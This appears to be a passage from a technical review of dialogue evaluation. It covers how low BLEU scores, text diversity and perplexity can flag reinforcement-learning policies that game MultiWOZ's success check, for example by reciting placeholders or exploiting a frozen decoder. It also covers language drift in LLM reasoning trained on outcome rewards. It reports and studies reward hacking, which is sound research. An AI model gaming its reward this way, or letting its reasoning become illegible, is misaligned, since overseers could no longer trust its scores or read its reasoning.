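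*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) compares automatic metrics with crowdworkers' ratings of 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels, written by three systems that had been told what to express. Overall, no metric reached even a moderate correlation with the ratings. For sentences that people found uninformative, however, correlations for BLEU and similar metrics lay between 0.3 and 0.5, while for average and good sentences they barely reached 0.2. BLEU is therefore better at recognising bad replies than at ranking decent ones, so a low score can help flag a gamed policy.

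But it doesn't do this reliably. One system in their study wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello" where the reference was "the donatello has internet". People rated the sentence 6 out of 6, but the average of its word-overlap metrics, rescaled to run from 1 to 6, was 1.4. Another sentence repeated "i but" over and over. People rated it 1, and its metric average was 1.1. A third described "a restaurant on the riverside called located at the riverside" and then trailed off. People also rated it 1, but its metric average was 2.4, well above that of the Donatello sentence.

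All these correlations are for single replies, but a suspicion of gaming usually starts from a whole system's score, where averaging over thousands of replies removes much of the noise. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) argues that results depend strongly on whether metrics are assessed on single replies or whole systems, and Novikova and colleagues found the metrics more dependable for whole systems. In conversation, however, the evidence for BLEU is weak at the system level too. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) compared rankings of systems for everyday chat and found no correlation between BLEU's ranking and the human one, although rankings from two halves of the human judges correlated at 0.87.

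Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) later tested four MultiWOZ systems with live users in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Paid workers talked to the systems and reported whether they had reached their goals. The paper reports that BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with human-judged success and 0.30 with the overall rating, while the success rate on the recorded corpus correlated negatively with both, at −0.46 and −0.40. Four systems are too few to support any of these numbers, and correlating the averages printed for the four gives a value near zero for BLEU. HDSA, a system that predicts a set of dialogue actions and then words them, had the highest BLEU score of the four but performed worst with the workers.

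*Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2021), however, justifies its use of inform, success and BLEU by citing Peng and colleagues, whose work it says showed that all three correlate well with human evaluation. The live test by Lubis and colleagues gives reason to doubt that this correlation holds across different kinds of systems. By 2026 such doubts had become the standard view, and *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) cites them as a reason for metrics that need no reference.

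### Low scores that mean nothing bad

As the paraphrase showed, a good reply can score zero just because it is worded differently. A reply can also score low because the system made a different decision from the clerk's. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants Indian food. The recorded clerk says that there are five Indian restaurants and asks about the price range, while a system says that there are five and asks about the area. The system's question is reasonable, and the customer would have to answer it eventually, but it asks for something else, so its wording has to differ from the reference. A policy that consistently asked about the area first would score lower in every such dialogue.

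Formatting also affects BLEU, because each research group turns the recorded replies into references with its own placeholders. For example, one clerk said that the Cafe Jello Gallery "has a free entrance fee". HDSA's data keeps the word "free", while DAMD's replaces it with a price placeholder and also leaves one mention of the gallery's name in plain text. Nekvinda and Dušek compared five such styles on the test set and found that only 17.52% of the replies containing placeholders were the same in all five.

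To measure the effect, they scored each system's output against references in several styles, after mapping the placeholders to a common set of names. The choice of style moved scores by up to about two points and changed how the systems ranked. Against references in the style of MultiWOZ 2.2, a corrected release of the dataset, UBAR led MarCo by 17.6 to 17.3. Against references in HDSA's style, MarCo led by 19.0 to 16.3. Most systems scored highest against references in the style they were trained on.

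Tokenisation, the splitting of text into words, can distort the score even more. The original MultiWOZ script splits on spaces. Newer models tend to write a full stop directly after the preceding word, so the script treats "[hotel_phone]." as a different word from "[hotel_phone]". Suppose a system reproduced the clerk's reply about the phone number exactly, but left out the spaces before the full stop and the question mark. The script would count 12 words instead of 14 and match only four of the reply's nine four-word phrases. The brevity penalty would take off another 15%, and the reply would score 53.7 instead of 100. According to Nekvinda and Dušek, some groups ignore this problem and others switch to a different BLEU program.

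Small gaps between papers are therefore uninformative. *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a success rate of 81.85% and a BLEU score of 17.10, against 78.51% and 18.03 for UBAR. A BLEU difference of 0.93 is too small to suggest a gamed objective. Larger gaps can be informative. LAVA scored between 10.5 and 11.4 in every placeholder style that Nekvinda and Dušek tried, and no other system in their comparison scored below 13. Placeholder style can't explain LAVA's low score, though a different strategy still could.

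### Low scores that a policy has earned

Malformed replies lose their longer matches first. A policy that shuffles the words of a good sentence keeps its single-word precision but loses nearly all its longer matches. Papineni and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where BLEU with long phrases tracked fluency better and BLEU with short ones tracked adequacy (whether the content was right). They suggested using shorter phrases for poor systems. When a BLEU score has collapsed, checking the four precisions separately is useful because a policy with a fair $p_1$ and a tiny $p_4$ has a different problem from one where both have collapsed.

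Papineni and colleagues included clipping in BLEU partly to stop systems from raising their scores by repeating words. Clipping limits how many times a repeated word can count as a match, so each extra copy of a placeholder increases the denominator of the precision score without increasing the numerator.

BLEU penalizes overloaded replies, those that add details nobody requested, much less than it penalizes paraphrases. Suppose a policy answers the tourist with "the phone number is [hotel_phone] . the address is [hotel_address] , [hotel_postcode] . would you like me to book it ?". This contains every word of the reference plus seven more, and the precisions are 14/21, 13/20, 11/19 and 9/18. The reply exploits the success check but scores 59.5, while the honest paraphrase got 0. A policy that learned to add two details to otherwise clerk-like sentences would lose some points, as DORA did,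 but its score wouldn't collapse.

A mid-range BLEU score, such as 11 or 12, could therefore come from an unusual but competent policy, from sloppy tokenisation, or from a habit of reciting addresses. A score near 1 has fewer possible causes.

### What to measure alongside BLEU

Nekvinda and Dušek recommend measuring the variety of a system's language, which requires no reference reply. After standardizing the placeholder names, they counted the distinct words and distinct trigrams (three-word sequences) that each system produced across the test set. The table shows some of their counts beside the BLEU scores, which use the MultiWOZ 2.2 references.

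| Replies from | BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | – | 1,407 | 25,212 |
| SOLOIST | 13.6 | 615 | 7,923 |
| UBAR | 17.6 | 478 | 5,238 |
| HDSA | 20.7 | 259 | 2,019 |
| LAVA | 10.8 | 176 | 708 |
| HDNO | 17.8 | 103 | 315 |

HDNO, like LAVA, was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. It uses only 103 distinct words across the entire test set and about 1.2% as many trigrams as the clerks, but its BLEU score is still slightly higher than UBAR's, so BLEU alone would not show anything unusual. SOLOIST has by far the most varied language of the 13 systems and one of the lowest BLEU scores. Both results are unsurprising given BLEU's formula, because common phrases are the most likely to match an unknown reference, and a system with more varied language will more often say something the clerk didn't.

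The three systems in the comparison that used reinforcement learning (HDNO, LAVA and SFN) had the least diverse output. This is consistent with the idea that training on task success narrows a policy's language to whatever the check rewards. Low diversity doesn't prove gaming, though, since a customer who needs a postcode may be satisfied with a system that uses only 103 words, and systems trained only by imitation are also far less varied than people. Trigram counts can reveal formulaic language but not incoherence, because a policy that wrote random words would produce an enormous number of distinct trigrams.

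Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, can fill part of that gap. Cheng and colleagues use it to score fluency, with a copy of GPT-2 they adapted to MultiWOZ. They also trained a classifier to judge whether neighbouring turns belong together, which should catch fluent but irrelevant replies. Novikova and colleagues had warned that fluency scores are weak on their own, because a system can satisfy a grammar check with readable sentences unrelated to the input.

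Many researchers now use a large language model to grade the conversation instead. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents that talk to a user, people and a model judge rated the same 360 dialogues. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and model ratings. In both papers, the model's ratings match human ratings much better than BLEU ever has in dialogue. A model judge could easily tell the paraphrase from the repeated placeholder.

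This advantage may not last if the judge becomes the training objective. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained on a model judge's scores. The researchers first compared candidate judges with human annotations and kept the two best criteria, similarity in meaning and completeness of information. The paper still gives examples of reward hacking by the trained models. BLEU can also be gamed once it is part of the reward.

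### From a low score to a suspicion

How much should a low BLEU score change one's mind about a policy with a high success rate? Write $G$ for "the policy games the success check", $H$ for "it doesn't", and $L$ for "its BLEU score is low". Among policies with high success, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(G\mid L)}{P(H\mid L)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(L\mid G)}{P(L\mid H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and it contains all the evidence the score provides. A low BLEU score is evidence of gaming only if gamed policies get low scores more often than honest policies do, and the innocent causes all raise $P(L\mid H)$.

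Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 policies have high success rates and 20 of them game the check. Of those 20, 15 have a BLEU score below 13, as do 24 of the other 80. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.30, or 2.5. Of the 39 policies with low scores, 15 are gaming the check, so a low score raises the probability of gaming from 20% to 38%. That is a reason to read some transcripts, but concluding that a low-scoring policy games the check would be wrong more often than right. A score above 13 lowers the probability to 5 in 61, about 8%, which is reassuring only if few gamed policies produce replies that resemble those of human clerks. Nobody has published the real frequencies.

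Suppose that each research group also reports the BLEU score of its supervised checkpoint, and that 14 of the gamed policies but only 4 of the honest ones score more than five points below their checkpoints. (These numbers are invented too.) The likelihood ratio is now 0.70/0.05, or 14, and 14 of the 18 policies with a large drop, or 78%, are gamed.

We can expect real numbers to differ in the same direction, because the checkpoint and the final policy are normally scored with the same placeholders, tokenisation, references and dialogue contexts. If a clumsy script lowers the final policy's score by four points, it probably lowers the checkpoint's by about as much, so most of the error cancels out when the two scores are compared. The difficulty of matching a single reference also affects both scores. The remaining difference mainly reflects how the second stage of training changed the replies.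 A BLEU score of 12 is therefore no sign of a gamed objective if the checkpoint also scored 12.

Replies can improve even when BLEU falls. Lubis and colleagues trained a policy with a learned estimate of long-term success as its reward, and its BLEU score fell from 17 to 14, averaged over five training runs. Its success rate on the corpus rose from 51.95% to 67.54%. Success also rose from 31.87% to 39.40% in conversations with a simulated user, which responds to the system's actual replies, and the share of completed bookings nearly doubled. The simulated user is only a program, but a policy that had merely learned to exploit the corpus scoring script would probably not have improved there.

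Lubis and colleagues describe such a decrease as quite common when reinforcement learning follows imitation. DORA's main configuration lost a similar amount, 2.65 points. A fall of about three points is therefore weak evidence of gaming, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because policies that don't game the objective show it too. The word-by-word policy of Zhao and colleagues lost 17.5 of its 18.9 points, and none of the benign causes comes close to explaining so large a loss within a single system.

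## Training word by word on task success

A simple training procedure caused the BLEU score to fall from 18.9 to 1.4. When Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment, nobody had built a program to play the tourist for MultiWOZ, so the system had to practise on the recorded conversations. Each round of training had four steps.

1. Pick one of the 8,438 training dialogues at random.
2. Have the model write a reply at every point where the clerk spoke. The context at each point stays as recorded, whatever the model wrote earlier.
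3. Run the success check on the whole set of replies.
4. Compute the policy gradient from the result and update the network.

Because the context never changes, Zhao and colleagues liken the task to a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which each choice earns a reward but does not affect later situations. The same success check determines the reward during training and the success rate in the published results. A trick that exploits the check in training will therefore probably work on the test set too, even though the dialogues there are new.

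### One action per word

In the word-level version, every word of every reply is a separate action. The update is the REINFORCE rule given earlier, with one term for each word the system wrote in the dialogue.

The policy chooses each word from its whole vocabulary. Nekvinda and Dušek counted 1,407 distinct words in the human clerks' replies in the test set. A vocabulary of that size allows about $10^{44}$ different 14-word replies, nearly all of them nonsense. Supervised training concentrates the probability on the sensible ones, but the gradient from task success does not keep it there.

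Credit is also hard to assign to individual words, because a dialogue can easily run to hundreds of words and the success check gives only one result for all of them. Zhao and colleagues say that learning is therefore slow and tends to settle on a poor policy.

### How placeholders crowd out grammar

These two weaknesses explain why word-level training is erratic, but not why it drifts towards placeholders. For that it helps to look at a single word choice. The network gives each word $v$ a score $\ell_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p(v)$. Averaged over samples, the gradient changes the score of $v$ in proportion to

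$$p(v)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid v]-\mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

A word's probability rises if dialogues that contain it at this point succeed more often than the average dialogue, and falls if they succeed less often. Suppose that a reply can begin with the placeholder [train_id], with "there" (as in "there are five trains") or with "what" (as in "what day?"), and that dialogues succeed 80% of the time after the placeholder and 60% after either ordinary word. The average is then 64%. The last column shows the probabilities after one update with a step size of 10.

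| First word | Probability | Success rate if chosen | Push on score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [train_id] | 0.20 | 80% | +0.032 | 0.29 |
| there | 0.50 | 60% | −0.020 | 0.43 |
| what | 0.30 | 60% | −0.012 | 0.28 |

The ordinary words lose probability although they did no harm. They merely fell below an average that the placeholder had raised.

The repetition needs a slightly different explanation, because a second [train_id] earns nothing once the check has counted the first. "Leaves" and another [train_id] then have the same expected return, so on average training favours neither. But training uses samples, so chance will sometimes favour the repeat, and no term in the gradient then restores the grammatical word. The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so rewarding [train_id] in one place can make it more likely in others. Once a reply has gone wrong,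 its opening words look like nothing in the clerks' conversations, so the network has learned little from imitation about how to continue. Zhao and colleagues don't trace the process word by word, so this account is a reconstruction, but it fits the output they print.

### The scores and a sample reply

| Replies from | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.33% | 60.96% |
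| After word-level reinforcement learning | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.07% |
| Human clerks | – | – | 90% | 82.3% |

Perplexity here measures how poorly the policy predicts the clerks' real replies in the test set. The checkpoint's perplexity was 3.98, equivalent to choosing each next word from about four equally likely options. After reinforcement learning, it was 17. Because the difference compounds with each word, a typical 14-word human reply became about 700 million times less probable under the policy.

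The inform and success rates are also consistent with a policy that recites details. Every successful dialogue also passes the inform test, so dividing the success rate by the inform rate gives the share of informed dialogues in which the system also mentioned every requested detail. This share is 85% for the checkpoint, 91% for the clerks and 98% for the word-level policy, even though the policy matched venues and trains to the tourists' goals less often than the clerks did.

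In the one exchange that Zhao and colleagues print, the system asks when the tourist would like to travel, and the tourist gives a day and a latest arrival time. The policy's reply begins "[train_id] is leaving [value_place] on [value_day] on [value_day]" and continues "on [train_id] [train_id] [value_count] [train_id] leaving". With the values filled in, the reply might read: "TR1234 is leaving Cambridge on Sunday on Sunday on TR1234 TR1234 5 TR1234 leaving." The tourist could find a train number in this, but no departure or arrival time. The first few words are left over from the clerks' English, and the check ignores three of the four copies of [train_id]. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to output entities continuously in order to "fool the evaluation script".

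One reply is weak evidence about a whole policy, though a BLEU score of 1.4 makes it unlikely that the others were much better. A more serious limitation is that nobody tested the system with users, so the claim that it served customers worse than the checkpoint is based only on reading its output.

The way the researchers chose the model may have made the problem worse. They allowed the word-level system any mixture of reward and imitation updates and selected the best version on validation data, which turned out to use no imitation. If "best" meant the highest success rate, as it seems to, this favoured whichever version had exploited the check most.

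### Mixing imitation back in

The usual remedy is to alternate reward training with supervised training on human dialogues. Zhao and colleagues took this method from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a system to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Lewis's team made one supervised update after every four reward updates. They also kept the system's practice partner fixed, because updating both sides led the pair away from human language. With these precautions, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. They add that this rise needn't mean worse language, since the system may have made different strategic decisions about what to say.

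On MultiWOZ, Zhao and colleagues tried much less imitation learning, with one imitation update per 100 reward updates. Perplexity and BLEU both improved, but the policy could not reach as high a success rate. They plot this result as a curve but don't give final figures. In the exchange about the train, the mixed policy offers a train with its departure time and asks whether the tourist would like a ticket, much as a clerk would.

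That reply contains [train_id] once and the garbled one contains it four times, but the success check treats them alike at this turn. Good English doesn't reduce the reward here, so it is a little puzzling that the imitation updates lowered the attainable success rate. This is probably because an imitation update applies to everything the clerks did, including their strategy. It pulls the policy back towards complete sentences, but also towards asking a question where naming a train would score, or leaving out a postcode that the check requires. A policy that imitated the clerks perfectly would presumably have a success rate near the checkpoint's 61%.

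Interleaving therefore protects the language but does not fix the reward. A policy can still exploit the check with clerk-like sentences. In Zhao and colleagues' negotiation experiment, a word-level policy exploited a loophole in its simulated partner despite the 4:1 ratio.

### Reward within a perplexity budget

To compare policies that trade language against reward, Zhao and colleagues propose the Language Constrained Reward curve. During training, they save a series of checkpoints and record two numbers for each checkpoint $i$: its perplexity $p_i$ on the test data and its average task reward $R_i$ in the test environment. The curve then gives, for each perplexity budget $x$, the best reward that any checkpoint achieved within it:

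$$y(x)=\max_i R_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i<x.$$

With a good training method, the curve climbs steeply at the left, where perplexity is still low. Two hypothetical training runs that end at the same point best illustrate the curve's advantage over a single pair of scores.

| Checkpoint | Run A: perplexity | Run A: success | Run B: perplexity | Run B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 61% | 4 | 61% |
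| 2 | 6 | 63% | 4.5 | 74% |
| 3 | 10 | 68% | 8 | 77% |
| 4 | 17 | 79% | 17 | 79% |

With a budget of 5, run B reaches 74% and run A only 61%, though the runs look equally suspect from their last checkpoints alone. Most of run B's improvement came before its language deteriorated, so its developers could stop at the second checkpoint and keep most of the benefit. In run A, success rose only as the language deteriorated, as one would expect if garbled replies were earning the reward. Zhao and colleagues' word-level policies resemble run A, since their task reward improved only as perplexity worsened. Policies that choose a whole reply at once largely avoid this trade-off.

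The curve can make methods look better than they are. A policy that recites addresses in fluent sentences may have low perplexity and high success, so it would look excellent. Taking the maximum over test-set results also slightly inflates every method's score, because some checkpoints score well by luck. And because the curve can only rise from left to right, it doesn't show any later checkpoint that was worse on both perplexity and success.

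### Language drift in earlier experiments

Researchers use the term "language drift" for this loss of human-like language under reward training. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe it as a general problem for goal-oriented dialogue systems, which gradually lose both grammar and meaning when training rewards only task completion. Their remedy, another form of periodic imitation, is to copy the system, train the copy briefly on the task, and then have the original imitate the copy's output.

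Zhao and colleagues cite *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) as one report of incomprehensible output. In its experiment, one program saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and another had to discover two of these attributes by exchanging symbols with it. When each had 64 symbols, the pair solved every training case, but the answering program mostly ignored the questions and sent private codes for each object. For example, the pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a filled red triangle. On objects they had not seen in training, the programs found both attributes only 25.6% of the time. They developed a code with consistent meanings only after Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabularies to three and four symbols and erased the answering program's memory between rounds.

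This failure differs from the one on MultiWOZ because these programs started with meaningless symbols and had no human language to lose. It shows that a task reward doesn't create human-like language, but not whether reward training destroys language that a model already has.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) provide a closer precedent in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. They first trained a model to caption pictures, then rewarded it when a listener, which was also learning, could use its message to pick the right picture out of two. On difficult pairs, the trained listener chose correctly 77% of the time with the original captions and 82% after reward training. Human listeners' accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. One message described a tent as "it is camping camping", followed by more repetitions of "camping". The share of the messages' three-word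 sequences that also occurred in human captions fell from 0.30 to 0.00.

This experiment measured the true reward, usefulness to people, which nobody measured on MultiWOZ. As the proxy reward rose, usefulness fell below that of the original captioning model, and word overlap fell sharply. A penalty for moving away from the original model brought overlap back to 0.22, but human accuracy recovered only to 69%, still below the original model's.

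The repetition also seems to be typical. In a translation game, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that pure policy-gradient training led to flatter and more repetitive word distributions. Rewarding text that a language model scored as probable helped with grammar, but the words still stopped matching the intended meaning. Such a policy would be harder to catch with a fluency score than one that repeats [train_id].

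### Drift in large language models

Recent work finds drift in large language models trained on outcome rewards, although it seldom looks like the MultiWOZ case. These models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. No part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is readable, just as no part of it depended on grammar in the MultiWOZ case.

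Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

the average divergence of the model $\pi$ from the distribution $P^{(HL)}$ of human language. This is almost what the Language Constrained Reward curve has on its horizontal axis. The logarithm of a policy's perplexity on human replies equals this divergence, measured per word, plus a constant that training can't change. By that measure, the word-level policy drifted by $\ln(17.11/3.98)$, or about 1.46 units per word.

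Sullivan and Koller prove that reward training on final answers sets no upper limit on drift, while supervised training does. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. This second theorem resembles the trade-off on MultiWOZ, but the drift it describes need not involve grammar. In the proof, the best policy always gives the single most likely answer, and that alone makes its divergence from human language infinite, even if its English is perfect. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, and that the theorem doesn't quantify the reward lost under a practical limit.

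Their experiments trained three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with five runs per method. To measure legibility, they gave other models part of each chain of reasoning and had them guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. For Qwen there was practically no difference. The original Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. One dataset and three small models can't settle that, but the MultiWOZ policy would fit the pattern, since reciting placeholders was certainly new behaviour. (They deliberately exclude endless repetition of one token, which they class with reward hacking,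 and study language that is strange but coherent.)

For larger models, the evidence is less consistent. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often included nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning, but that their final answers were coherent. When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with a different hosting company, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the apparent drift may therefore have come from how the first company ran the model. DeepSeek itself reported mixed English and Chinese in the reasoning of R1-Zero. Sullivan and Koller note that penalising the mixture made the text more readable but reduced performance, much as interleaved imitation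 did on MultiWOZ.

Drift in text meant for users is milder. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine recent models with human writers and found that all nine used more rare word sequences and more constructions such as "the conversation is eating its own tail", in which a nonliving subject takes a verb meant for living things. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a language model to complete a task in fewer words, and its phrasing became less human-like. This supports the idea that pressure for brevity contributes to the drift, rather than outcome rewards alone. The trend can be reversed, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

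## Policies that choose a whole reply at once, and ways to keep them close to human language

In word-by-word training, the reward influences every word choice, so training can ruin a policy's grammar while changing its strategy. To separate grammar from strategy, Zhao and colleagues built a second kind of system in the same 2019 work. It first picks a latent action, a short learned code for the whole reply, and then turns the code into words. Reinforcement learning changes only how the system picks the code.

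### One code per turn

An encoder network reads the context $c$ and assigns probabilities to codes. The system samples a code $z$, and a decoder network writes the reply $x$ from it. The probability of picking $z$ and then writing $x$ is

$$p(x,z\mid c)=p_{\theta_d}(x\mid z)\,p_{\theta_e}(z\mid c),$$

where $\theta_e$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the encoder and the decoder. The decoder works from the code alone, so the code has to carry everything about the conversation that should affect the reply.

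In the version that did best on MultiWOZ, a code consists of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values. That allows about ten trillion codes, far fewer than the $10^{44}$ possible 14-word replies. Another version uses 200 real numbers drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

Both networks first learn from the clerks' replies, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid c)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left[p(z\mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\right].$$

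The first term is the log probability of what the clerk wrote. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$, which is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $P$ puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under $Q$. Here $Q$ is a prior, a distribution fixed in advance, which is uniform for the symbols and standard normal for the real numbers. Zhao and colleagues used a small penalty weight, $\beta=0.01$.

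Reinforcement learning then freezes the decoder and updates the encoder with

$$\nabla_{\theta_e}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_{\theta_e}\log p_{\theta_e}(z_t\mid c_t)\right].$$

The sum has one term per turn instead of the word-level version's one per word, which makes it easier to tell which choices earned the reward.

The more usual way to train such a model in the imitation stage is to draw the codes from a helper network that also takes the clerk's reply as input. That reply isn't available in actual use, so the decoder then receives codes from a different distribution. With Gaussian codes, a model trained this way had a BLEU score of 7.54 and a perplexity of 712, against 19.3 and 4.06 for a model trained with the objective above. Neither model had received any task reward, so unfamiliar codes were apparently enough to make the decoder's English much worse.

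### Success without gibberish

| Replies from | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-action checkpoint | 4.05 | 19.1 | 67.98% | 57.36% |
| After latent-action reinforcement learning | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.78% | 79.2% |
| After word-level reinforcement learning | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.07% |

The two trained policies have nearly the same success rate, but only the latent-action policy still writes comprehensible English. In the exchange about the train, it names a train, gives its departure and arrival times and offers to book it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method "does not lead to incomprehensible language generation".

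The evidence supports that for this policy, with some qualifications. Its BLEU score fell by 6.3 points, more than twice the drop in DORA's main configuration. Among dialogues that passed the inform test, the share in which the system also gave every requested detail rose from 84% to 96%, compared with 91% for the human clerks. So this policy also learned to give details more reliably than the clerks did, though in proper sentences. Zhao and colleagues describe it as learning to give more information, but the scores don't measure whether customers would have wanted it.

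Zhao and colleagues also found that the Gaussian version trained badly and often diverged. They suspected that because real-valued codes have no bounds, exploration was reaching codes the supervised stage had never covered, where the decoder's behaviour is undefined.

In *LAVA*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) worried that a code learned from the context might describe the conversation so far rather than the action to take. They therefore trained an auto-encoder, which compresses a clerk's reply into a code and then reconstructs the reply from it. In their best version, the KL penalty during imitation uses the auto-encoder's codes for the clerk's real reply instead of the fixed prior. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

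This raised the success rate from 57.96% to 83.38%, and BLEU fell from about 18 to 12. The same policy scores 94.8% for success on a newer version of the official script, which no longer requires a train's ID if the user didn't ask for it. Lubis and colleagues count it as a strength that LAVA supplies the requested details in nearly every dialogue where it has found the right venue, but a policy that recites everything would do that too. They report BLEU only for completeness and call such metrics potentially misleading. They also acknowledge that the success rate is limited because the user's lines are fixed, and that only an evaluation with people could show how well LAVA performs.

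### Exploiting a frozen decoder

A frozen decoder did little to keep replies close to human language. Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas (2022), in *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*, trained TCUP, a system with Gaussian codes, and got the same kind of gibberish that word-level training had produced. They compare the decoder to a weak simulator. Programs that learn to play video games sometimes find flaws in the simulated world that let them earn points without playing as intended, and a dialogue policy can exploit a decoder in a similar way.

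The decoder can turn any code of 200 numbers into text, but during imitation learning it was trained only on codes like those the encoder was then producing. Its output for other codes is more or less arbitrary. Some of that output is long and full of placeholders, which makes it more likely to contain the placeholder that the success check requires. The policy gradient then moves the encoder towards codes that produce such replies, and the decoder's parameters don't have to change.

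Vlastelica and colleagues report that with no constraint on the codes, a policy can reach a state-of-the-art success rate with a BLEU score of effectively 0. In one exchange they print, a hotel guest gives the number of people and nights and asks for the reference number. The reply mixes [hotel_name] with [hotel_reference], then repeats [hotel_phone], and ends with dozens of repetitions of "-ly [hotel_name]". The "-ly" is left over from phrases like "moderately priced", which the data splits into a placeholder and an ending. In another exchange, the user asks for "just the address please". The policy gives an attraction's address, postcode and phone number, then repeats them several times in nearly correct English until the reply breaks off.

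### A penalty on the codes, and replay

Vlastelica and colleagues add two constraints. The first subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

$$r(x,c)=\text{succ}(x,c)-\beta\,D_{KL}\left[\pi(z\mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\right],$$

where $\pi(z\mid c)$ is the encoder's current distribution over codes and $p(z)$ is the standard normal prior from the imitation stage.

A simplified example shows how strongly $\beta$ can affect the policy's replies. Suppose a code is a single number, which the encoder draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The divergence from the prior is then $\mu^2/2$. Suppose codes around 1 give ordinary replies, which pass the check 60% of the time, and codes around 4 give strings of placeholders, which pass 95% of the time. Their divergences are 0.5 and 8. With $\beta=0.05$, the average rewards are 0.575 for ordinary replies and 0.55 for placeholders,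 so the policy produces ordinary replies. With $\beta=0.01$, the rewards are 0.595 and 0.87, so it produces placeholders.

This penalty depends on the codes and not on the words, so a code near the centre of the prior incurs almost no penalty even if it produces a fluent recital of addresses. A very large $\beta$ doesn't solve this, because at zero divergence the encoder draws from the same distribution whatever the customer has said, and the replies no longer depend on the conversation.

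The second constraint is replay. The system stores replies from successful dialogues and, with probability $\lambda$, puts a stored reply into the training batch in place of a new one. It doesn't store replies from failed dialogues, since one bad reply can make a dialogue fail even if the others were fine. The earliest successes come from a policy that still resembles the supervised checkpoint, so replaying them pulls the policy back towards its original language. But the system selects replies by task success, so once the policy starts producing gamed replies that pass the success check, it stores those too. A high $\lambda$ also ties the policy to its early experience and limits exploration.

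Vlastelica and colleagues tested the parts separately, averaging three runs for each configuration. The KL penalty and replay each improved both success and BLEU. Replay helped more, particularly with BLEU, and using both worked better still. Results also varied more from run to run without replay.

Replay did not fully eliminate the repetition. In one conversation from a policy trained with replay, most of the replies are ordinary, but when the user asks about a type of food, the policy gives the number of restaurants and then repeats [restaurant_name] more than a dozen times. One such reply among several normal ones wouldn't bring a BLEU score close to zero.

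### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Vlastelica and colleagues varied the strength of the two constraints and traced a trade-off front, along which a policy can raise its success rate only by lowering its BLEU score. The score they report for TCUP therefore depends partly on their choice to aim for a BLEU score competitive with LAVA's and then raise success as far as they could. The last column of the table is the success rate divided by the inform rate.

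| System | BLEU | Inform | Success | Share of informed dialogues with all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCUP | 10.3 | 96.3% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| TCUP, categorical codes | 14.3 | 96.1% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| LAVA-Cat, categorical codes | 10.8 | 95.9% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| LAVA, Gaussian codes | 16.2 | 89.7% | 77.6% | 86.5% |

TCUP had the highest success rate published at the time. Its categorical version scores 3.8 points lower on success but four points higher on BLEU, which many designers would consider a good trade. Success alone would rank the categorical version below LAVA-Cat, but it trails by only 1.4 points and leads by 3.5 on BLEU.

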